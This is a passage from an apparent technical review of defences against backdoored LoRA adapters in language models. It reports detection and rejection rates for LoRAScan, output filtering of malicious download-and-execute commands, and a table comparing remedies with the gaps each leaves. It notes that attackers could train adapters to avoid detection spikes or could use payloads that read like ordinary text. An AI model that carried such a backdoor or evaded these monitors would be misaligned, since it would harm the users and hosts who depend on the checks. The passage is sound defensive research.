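Before using the adapter, the host runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. The host then compares each new prompt's scores at those matrices with their normal values, and rejects the prompt before the model writes anything if the average is too high.

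Across 75 backdoored adapters on five models, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts when it monitored only the selected matrices, compared with 81% when it monitored every matrix and 55% when it monitored a random 5%. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check took about 30 milliseconds.

It also accepted 96.6% of clean prompts and wrongly rejected the other 3.4%. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the chosen threshold should have rejected only about 0.1%. Forty prompts are too few to set such an extreme threshold reliably, so a host with more samples of a customer's normal traffic could probably do better. In the earlier reach calculation, one tenant received 10,000 requests a day, ten of them with the trigger. LoRAScan would typically stop all ten, but it would also reject about 340 ordinary requests.

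A host that keeps adapters separate already calculates *Ax* for every request, so the method suits shared serving. It can't work on a merged model, where *Ax* is no longer calculated separately, and a customer who only has API access can't run it. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to avoid the spikes, but they don't test this. Rejection is also a poor remedy if the trigger is a request that customers often need to make, because they would lose that service.

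### Filtering the output

An output filter needs no access to the model's internals and can work regardless of how the backdoor was introduced. In Fu and Gao's main experiment, the backdoor produced 145 malicious commands before any repair, and a filter stopped 144 without blocking any clean answers. They also rewrote the command in six ways. A filter that searched for known addresses missed two, while one that recognised a download followed by execution caught all six.

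These commands are easy to filter because a program has to be able to run them, which limits how far an attacker can disguise them. Fu and Gao acknowledge that such a filter can't recognise a phishing message in ordinary language.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Access needed | Cost | Harm to the useful task | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the adapter | Control over which adapter runs | Finding or training a replacement | Total loss until then | Backdoors in the base model |
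| Retrain on clean data | Ability to train the adapter; clean examples | About 1 to 9 minutes on a very small model | Can overwrite the skill or weaken refusals | Backdoors that the clean examples don't affect |
| Project out one direction | Adapter weights; the base model | About 5 seconds on a very small model | Weakens clean adapters too | Backdoors spread over several directions; new poisoned training |
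| Edit with a known trigger | All weights; the trigger | No training | Under 1% on average | Triggers the defender doesn't know |
| Steer towards refusal | Internal states while the model runs | About 15 seconds of setup | 1.4 to 2.3 points in mathematics | About half of the successful attacks; probably payloads unrelated to refusal |
| Reject triggered requests | The adapter's internal values | 12 seconds of setup; 30 milliseconds per request | Rejects 3.4% of clean prompts | Probably adapters trained to avoid spikes |
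| Filter outputs | Outputs only | A check on each answer | No false alarms in one small test | Payloads that look like ordinary text |

A customer whose provider keeps the weights private can switch adapters, filter outputs and, if the service allows it, retrain the adapter. But someone with enough clean data to retrain a suspect adapter can usually train a new one instead, which won't contain the old backdoor. Repair therefore makes most sense for a downloaded adapter whose publisher never released the training data.

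A host can also combine defences that fail for different reasons. If an adapter writes commands for a computer to run, request rejection would let through about 15 of every 1,000 triggered prompts. An output filter would then stop nearly all of the resulting commands, unless the attacker had found a trigger and a payload that evade both defences.
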